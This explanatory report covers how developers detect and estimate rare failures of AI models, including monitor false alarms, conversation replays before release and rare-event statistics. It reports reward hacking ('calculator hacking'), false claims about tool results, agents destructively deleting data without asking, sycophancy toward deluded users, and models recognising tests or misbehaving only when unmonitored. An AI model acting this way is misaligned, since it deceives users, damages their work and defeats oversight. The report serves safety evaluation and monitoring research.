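The failures known from public use don't include those that nobody noticed. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into a fault that initially affected one request in 125, even though users were already complaining. If a fault made one answer in a million slightly worse, the people who received those answers would have little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

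## Which failures users and monitors notice

A developer can learn from a failure only once someone recognises it. Suppose a failure occurs with probability p per use, and users or monitors recognise only a share d of failures (the detection probability). By the rule of three, it then takes about 3/(p·d) uses to have a 95% chance of recognising one. If d is 12%, a failure that occurs once in a million messages takes about 25 million messages to find, compared with three million if every failure were recognised.

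ChatGPT received 25 million messages every 14 minutes in June 2025. At that volume, a low detection probability would hardly matter if it were the same for every failure mode. But suppose a model has 100 equally common failure modes, and users always recognise 12 of them and never the other 88. The average detection probability is 12%, but no amount of use will reveal those 88.

### Failures that pass without a reaction

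Potts and Sudhof estimated how often users react to failures in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people who wrote them got free access in return for letting researchers publish the conversations. Potts and Sudhof took the English ones, removed immediate refusals and anything marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then labelled each one. It found some failure in 63% of them:

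| Type of failure | Meaning | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | The user gave no overt reaction | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

In the most common pattern among the invisible failures, the user stopped writing before getting what he had asked for. In other common patterns, the model answered a slightly different question than the user had asked, or confidently gave a wrong answer that the user accepted.

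The invisible share of failures was as high as 79% partly because many conversations were short. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message, so there was no reaction to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The definition of failure also includes answers that were merely inadequate or irrelevant, and some users who left without comment may have been satisfied.

The labels are also less certain than they look. Three AI models first marked each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 then chose a label from a summary of those marks, without seeing the conversation. GPT-5.4 chose the same label in 94% of cases, but both models read the same summary. Agreement on whether an answer contained a factual error was only 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

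To check whether the results still hold, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is informative, although Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with the others and may have missed mistakes for the same reason it made them. The finding about visibility is much weaker because no user saw the new answers or could object to them.

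The chance of detecting a failure also depends on the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to check it. The 12% is a poor guide for rare failures, because almost everyone whose home directory disappears will notice, while someone who reads a wrong but plausible dosage may never find out.

### Searching for worsening moods

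Even a visible reaction helps only if the developer learns of it, and a user who types "that's wrong" and closes the window has not filed a report. In work Sheahan describes, OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

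The judges can find problems that users never complain about. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh tactics. The user grew anxious about whether she would reply but did not complain about ChatGPT, so a search for complaints would have missed the conversation. In other cases, the judges found faults that users seemed unable to notice. They also reproduced well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. This suggests that they can recognise common faults, but it is little evidence that they can recognise rare ones.

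Suppose that the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that these conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach. They would still contain only about 10% of all breaches, so a search limited to them would miss the other 90%.

### A million false alarms

A developer could have a monitor check every message instead. Suppose that it checks a billion messages, that one in a million contains a failure, and that it catches 99% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. It will catch 990 of the 1,000 failures but also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,000 will mark a real failure.

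In general, if a is the share of harmless messages that a monitor wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

In June 2025, ChatGPT received about a billion messages every nine hours. If a monitor flagged one in a thousand of them, checking the million flags at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If the monitor correctly flagged one real failure per million messages, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in a million for half of its flags to be real.

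Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that monitor computer systems for intruders, concluding that their limiting factor is the false-alarm rate. In the example, catching every failure instead of 99% would add only ten real cases, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would spare reviewers 900,000 false alarms.

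Existing monitors have far higher false-alarm rates than the one in the example. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI models that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. If 2% of references were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be mistaken. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined programs that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One of them ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but if attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. If one case in a million were an attack, about one flag in 250,000 would be correct at the same error rates.

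Scores on a prepared test can hide this problem, because such tests contain far more failures than ordinary traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures caught, is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work in real use. Sheahan reports F1 scores for OpenAI's judges on a test set with extra problem cases. GPT-5 scored higher than the older models o3 and o1, but we can't infer from that how many false alarms it would raise among a billion ordinary messages.

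False alarms distort any count of rare failures, as they distort OpenAI's estimates for psychosis. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 0.11% of harmless messages instead of 0.1%, it would raise 100,000 more flags, a hundred times the number of actual failures.

A developer can pass the flagged messages to a slower and better monitor. If that monitor dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the real cases, about 1,000 false alarms and 980 real cases would remain, few enough for people to read. But this estimate is optimistic, because the harmless messages that reach the second monitor are similar enough to failures that the first one flagged them.

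Screening loses some real cases as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations before a larger one classified those that passed. In a check against human labels, the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations it was meant to keep and missed the rest. OpenAI's LASER method also combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which data to evaluate.

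### Grouping similar cases

Reviewers can save more time by judging flags in groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that uses a language model to summarise each conversation. The tool converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which are close together for similar conversations, and uses them to group the conversations. A model then gives each group a title and a description. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000.

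If the million false alarms fell into groups of about 1,000 and the 990 real cases formed one more group, a reviewer spending five minutes per group could judge them all in about 83 hours instead of 16,700. The false alarms from Anthropic's own safety monitors did form such groups. The monitors flagged many requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain a lot of personal information, and many conversations about the fighting strength of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

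Tamkin and colleagues found these groups by comparing the monitors' flags with a second model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. Where the ratings were high but flags were few, the monitors had probably missed something. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

Grouping conversations can also reveal a problem that is invisible in any single one. Clio found requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service.

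Clio can miss rare failures because, to protect privacy, it normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, it takes 50 million conversations on average to produce 50 cases, but only three million for a 95% chance of at least one. Anthropic lifts this limit for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

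The groups also depend on what the summaries describe. If the summaries give the topic of each conversation, three cases of a model deleting files without asking may end up in separate groups for spreadsheets, holiday photographs and tax returns. Sheahan's judges avoid some of this by writing down what went wrong and then grouping those diagnoses.

### Failures that users like

Some users are pleased when a model misbehaves. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, to replace their own moral judgements with the AI's, or to leave important personal decisions to it. Severe cases involving false beliefs made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them.

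In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were rated thumbs-up more often than average. So were conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, for example by regretting a message Claude had written for them. The ratings were therefore useful mainly for detecting harm that users had already recognised.

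Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. But if users approve of flattery, as they did in GPT-4o's thumbs-up data, having more users will only add more approving ratings. Searching for users whose moods worsen may also miss these cases, because someone who is told he is a prophet may well feel happier. Sharma and colleagues found such cases by giving a model written descriptions of the problem, so they had to think of the problem first.

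### Harm to people outside the conversation

The person harmed by a failure may never see the conversation. In the cases of possible false belief that Sharma and colleagues studied, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Claude also gave users confident judgments of their partners, calling them "narcissistic" or "abusive". A partner who loses a relationship over such a judgment cannot give feedback on the conversation, and the user may be grateful for the advice.

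One of Sheahan's examples shows how much finding such harm may depend on luck. A user had ChatGPT rewrite messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge examined the conversation only because the pleas made the user seem distressed, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

The people affected may not know that an AI was involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a bot built on GPT-3, an early language model, that answered questions on Reddit for a week without anyone detecting it. Readers upvoted its comments.

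When an agent acts on its own, even its user may notice a failure too late to undo the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a case in which Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. The loss was obvious to the user, but most attempts to recover the files failed.

### Conversations closed to analysis

Privacy rules prevent any monitoring of some conversations. The published results from Clio exclude business customers, and even Anthropic's safety investigations exclude certain trusted organisations whose agreements forbid the company to keep their data.

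If half of all conversations were closed and failures were equally common in both halves, a developer would need twice as much traffic to find a given failure, which is a small loss at ChatGPT's scale. But the developer can't itself find a failure that occurs only in closed conversations, for example in software that a hospital uses under such an agreement. It then depends on the hospital's staff to notice and report the failure.

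Privacy constraints also limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing one conversation at a time. They could not see whether users acted on bad advice unless the users said so in the same conversation, so they regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound. OpenAI noted in 2026 that signs of danger can be spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A monitor that checks each message separately may miss such cases every time, however accurately it classifies single messages.

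### Models that expect to be watched

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Models can sometimes recognise tests, and one might also learn to misbehave only in conversations it classifies as unmonitored. In that case, more users may not lead to more detection. Suppose the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 of those conversations and never in the others. If it always classifies them correctly, a monitor will find no misbehaviour, whether it reads a thousand conversations or a billion.

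But if the model mistakes 1% of monitored conversations for unmonitored ones, it will misbehave in one in 100,000 monitored conversations. A sample of about 300,000 monitored conversations would then have a 95% chance of including a failure. Users could also report misbehaviour in unmonitored conversations, if they can see it and would object to it.

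## Replaying real conversations before release

A developer that has stored its users' conversations doesn't have to wait for the public to see how a new model handles ordinary requests. It can give the old requests to the new model and check the answers before release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a test of this method, which it calls Deployment Simulation. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it, the developer takes these steps:

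1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and remove the old model's answer and everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an automated search look through the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions count how many answers contain each kind of failure. The resulting share is the forecast.
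5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

For the user who lost his spreadsheet rows, the replay would stop at his request for a macro. The new model would write its own macro, and a grader could check whether it would delete entire rows without asking. Nobody would run the macro, so the grader would have to spot the danger by reading the code.

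### The test on four releases

OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For the three older models, the team already had the outcomes when it made its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results for GPT-5.4 come from these new forecasts, which the outcomes could not have influenced, but OpenAI did not have these exact forecasts when it decided to release the model.

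The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurred in ten of every 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would have been either 15 or about seven. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and the worst.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
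| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast was the most useful because it showed that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. A developer who learns this in advance can retrain the model or delay its release.

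OpenAI also compared the replay with a set of difficult test prompts it had collected from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

The gap is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model failed on any of the prompts about extremism, so the prompts predicted no change, and OpenAI counted this as wrong each time. A test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes. But without the extremism cases, the gap would be much smaller, with the replay right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven.

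Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption would also have had a median error of about 1.5 times, according to the rates that Williams and colleagues publish. The replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average by the scoring rule that the team had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in eight. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be.

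### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web, a new failure that OpenAI was not yet tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, it told users it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted.

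When OpenAI later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, its automated search found calculator hacking, so a replay before the model's release in November 2025 would have exposed the failure. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed the same behavior at a similar rate on public conversations from 2023 and 2024, so the requests that triggered it were not new. Replays are well suited to finding failures like this, where a new model responds badly to a familiar request.

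Calculator hacking was also common. OpenAI says its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. This suggests that it occurred more often than once in 310 answers, the rate at which GPT-5.4 stated facts that its own reasoning contradicted. By the rule of three, about 930 ordinary messages would then have been enough for a 95% chance of at least one case. We can learn little from this finding about how well the search would work for rare failures, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

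The replay then underestimated the same failure in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11, so the replay had forecast a fall, but the rate rose. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the actual failure rates, apart from chance variation. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT rather than from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

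These differences may be fixable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar check with GPT-5.5, in which the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. A replay with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, showed no calculator hacking. But OpenAI had changed its replay so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the actual rates.

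### Failures too rare for a replay

At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages, OpenAI's limit for replays, would happen about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 260 times a day, but a million replays would probably miss it. A developer would need 30 million replays for a 95% chance of including it, unless they used statistical methods designed for lower rates.

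Searching for new kinds of failure is less sensitive than counting known ones. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They assumed that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten such kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds of failure more common than about one in 35,000 answers.

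An automated search probably won't notice every new failure that appears ten times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the monitor that checks its programming agents. OpenAI took serious cases that the monitor normally recognised and removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases as at least moderately severe, but gave fewer than half of them the higher rating that usually leads to human review. The instructions wouldn't describe a new kind of misbehaviour, so reviewers would probably miss many cases unless they also looked at those with lower ratings.

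### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer before release than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reports that signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run.

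Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise than conventional tests because real people wrote the requests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as questions worded like an exam. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

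The team also searched the model's private notes for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays, and 76% of tests of whether the model would cheat on programming tasks.

The method therefore avoids much of the problem, at least for GPT-5.2. A more capable model may notice subtler signs of a test. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. A replay would be especially valuable for such a model, but only if it couldn't recognise the replay too.

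### Replaying the work of programming agents

A programming agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. An agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and the result of each command depends on files and services that have changed since. If an unreleased model could act on real systems during the replay, it might delete real data, which is the kind of harm the replay is meant to predict.

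OpenAI got around this by having a second AI model simulate the results of the commands. It tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex. For realism, it gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

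Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed employees' sessions using both the new model and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, though almost always in minor ways. With either model, about 0.01% of sessions contained an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi still considers the result a step backwards.

The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase in these serious actions, and OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its own staff used the model. In one case, an employee had allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The similar increases are encouraging evidence for the method, although some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

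OpenAI warns that these results are better evidence of risks inside the company than of the public's experience. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the replayed sessions contained the trigger for the home directory deletions that users reported after the release.

### What is lost with older conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but anyone can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations, and used the failure rates to forecast those in real use. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

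This loss is surprisingly small, given that the conversations were two to three years old. Most everyday requests seem to have changed little, or at least not in ways that affect these failures. About 67% of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

The loss was much larger for work that people now give to agents. In six categories related to such work, including false claims about tools or finished tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably dominate this figure, because the average error across all kinds of misaligned behaviour was only a factor of 3.6. Still, it makes sense that errors were larger for this work, since few people in 2023 asked chatbots to run programs or carry out long tasks.

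The two sets of conversations differ in more than age. WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish what they wrote, so they may have avoided private subjects. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of older requests, different users and missing tools, and can't show how much each contributes.

### Contexts that no user has created yet

OpenAI's own collection also has gaps. The replays of ChatGPT left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The replays could not have revealed, for example, a failure that occurs only when someone uploads a scanned contract.

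Each replay also ends after one new answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or where the conversation would have gone. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This may hold for the average rates they measured but not for a failure that builds up over hours, such as a model gradually encouraging someone's delusion. In a replay, the earlier answers come from the old model, which may have been more careful.

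Within these limits, a developer can improve the chance of finding rare failures by replaying each past conversation several times. For example, the pharmacists who paste in prescriptions written in Burmese make up one user in 10,000, and the model fails on one in 100 of their messages. A random sample of 200,000 messages would contain about 20 of theirs. If the new model answers each message once, the chance of seeing the failure is about 18%. If it answers each one 15 times, the chance rises to 95%, without more pharmacists needing to use the model.

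But if no pharmacist has ever pasted such a prescription into ChatGPT, the sample contains no such messages, and repeating the others won't help. The same is true when a developer releases a new kind of product. Before OpenAI introduced its "dots" in September 2026, it had no public conversations with these agents to replay. A tester could invent some, but would have to guess what people would ask an agent that acts without being prompted.

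## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

In the pharmacist example, replaying 20 stored messages 15 times each was enough because the model failed on one answer in 100. If it failed on one in a million, the same 20 messages would need about 150,000 replays each. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem of estimating such rates when ordinary sampling would take too much computation. Several groups have since published methods that need far fewer answers, some of which can estimate rates as low as one in a billion. These methods cast doubt on the claim that a developer can learn about the rarest failures only through mass use.

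### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

An ordinary test records whether the model failed on each input. After one answer, an input that causes a failure once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same as one that causes a failure once in a billion. The two differ in their elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the failure on any one try. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every input in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast how risky the worst input in a much larger set will be.

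This works because the largest values in big samples tend to behave in regular ways. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood, shows that under fairly general conditions they follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

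ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

The highest score among n inputs is roughly the score that a share 1/n of all inputs exceed. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

ψ(n) ≈ −(ln n + b)/a

The highest score therefore rises by the same amount each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

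Suppose that among 1,000 inputs the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The tenth highest of 1,000 is about the highest one would expect among 100. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of inputs | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
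| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

If the model had answered each of the 1,000 inputs once, the developer would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast is that 100,000 inputs will probably include one on which the model fails about once in 60 tries. This forecast depends heavily on the few riskiest inputs among the 1,000. If the model had failed on the riskiest one once in 30,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be one failure in 310 tries.

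Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs to forecast how bad the worst input would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. That curve mostly reflects ordinary inputs, so it describes extreme ones badly.

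The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. But many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the experiment mostly measured how likely the model was to write one exact sentence. That probability is easy to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences.

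In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 whole answers to each of 10,000 inputs and checked them for a keyword that indicated the failure. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half of the answers to the worst input would show the failure.

A large set of inputs can also be dangerous even if no single input is, because many small chances of failure add up. When forecasts based on 1,000 inputs estimated the chance of at least one failure, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

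These tests extrapolated at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting failures in a day of ChatGPT's traffic from 1,000 inputs would require extrapolating more than six orders of magnitude. In the example above, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 45% at a billion inputs, but nobody has checked whether such lines stay straight that far. Jones and colleagues think the lines could, and say that checking with billions of test inputs would be too expensive.

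### Sampling from an altered model

Extrapolation requires each test input's elicitation probability, which is hard to measure when the model almost never fails. Importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events, can reduce the number of answers needed. The developer makes a version of the model that fails often, samples answers from it, and corrects the estimate for the change to the model.

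The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes at each step. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. A developer can therefore calculate how likely any answer x is under the original model, p(x), and under the altered one, q(x). With k answers from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

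(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose that only one answer counts as a failure, and that the original model gives it once in 10,000 tries. The altered model gives it once in five tries, so each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/5, or 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are failures, and their weights add up to 100/2,000. Dividing that total by the 500 answers gives one in 10,000, the correct rate. To reach the same precision with the original model, a developer would need about 1.25 million answers.

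The method needs more answers when a model can fail in several ways. Suppose the original model gives failing answer A eight times in 100,000 and failing answer B twice in 100,000, while the altered model gives A once in five tries but B only once in 10,000. About 95% of runs of 500 answers will contain no B, and their estimates will centre on eight in 100,000, which is 20% too low. If B appears once, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 48 in 100,000, nearly five times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but a developer who does one run will see only one of these results.

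Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they chose the most likely token at every step. When each model answered every request 10,000 times, choosing tokens partly at random, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

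To make an altered model, Angell and colleagues collected examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing, between the two. They then added the average difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. Adding more of this difference produces more failures but makes the altered model less like the original, so the weights vary more. They therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one expected to give the most stable estimates. Some settings change the activations only for the first few tokens, and the original model writes the rest of the answer.

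The method could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Overall, it needed one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers as ordinary sampling to agree with rates counted from 10,000 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which Angell and colleagues tested on two models with 20 leading questions for each behavior. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest for flattery, the rarer of the two in these tests.

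The check is weak for the rarest failures, though. If a request produces a failure once in 10,000 answers on average, about 37% of samples of 10,000 answers will contain none. The comparison left out requests with no observed failures, so the lowest rates in it tend to come from requests that happened to produce one. The method also gave some estimates far below one in a billion, too low to confirm by counting.

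Angell and colleagues still used these estimates to study the effect of wording. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make failures more likely, and the estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request for demeaning advice, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of the 25 versions. The researchers confirmed by ordinary sampling that versions with high estimates produced failures sooner. A developer who precisely measures the failure rate for one wording may therefore learn little about how often the model fails when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

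Measuring many wordings helps with these estimates. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But if they divided the wordings at random, almost every original request would have had versions in both groups. This would test how well the method predicts the risk from new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from requests on new subjects.

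### Rates down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton had studied a different source of randomness, the choice of input. In their tests the model always picks its most likely next token, so the same input always gives the same result. They asked how often a random input would make the model pick a particular target token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu studied the same problem for targets that appear between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

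Their method breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. It starts with 2,000 sets of internal activations and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the model's first choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that lowers the score below the level already reached. Then it repeats this from the new level. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round, so about 23 rounds of keeping 40% are enough to reach one in a billion.

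Parulekar and Liu also wanted a fairer way to compare methods. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p of a true probability q with a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is a problem because some methods often return zero for the rarest targets. The new scoring rule adds a small constant to keep that penalty finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

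This choice changed which method performed better. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the stepwise method had an average loss of 17 on the smallest model, compared with 67 for the best of Wu and Hilton's methods. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, its loss was 670, compared with 8 for the older method, which tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a less accurate method that errs on the high side.

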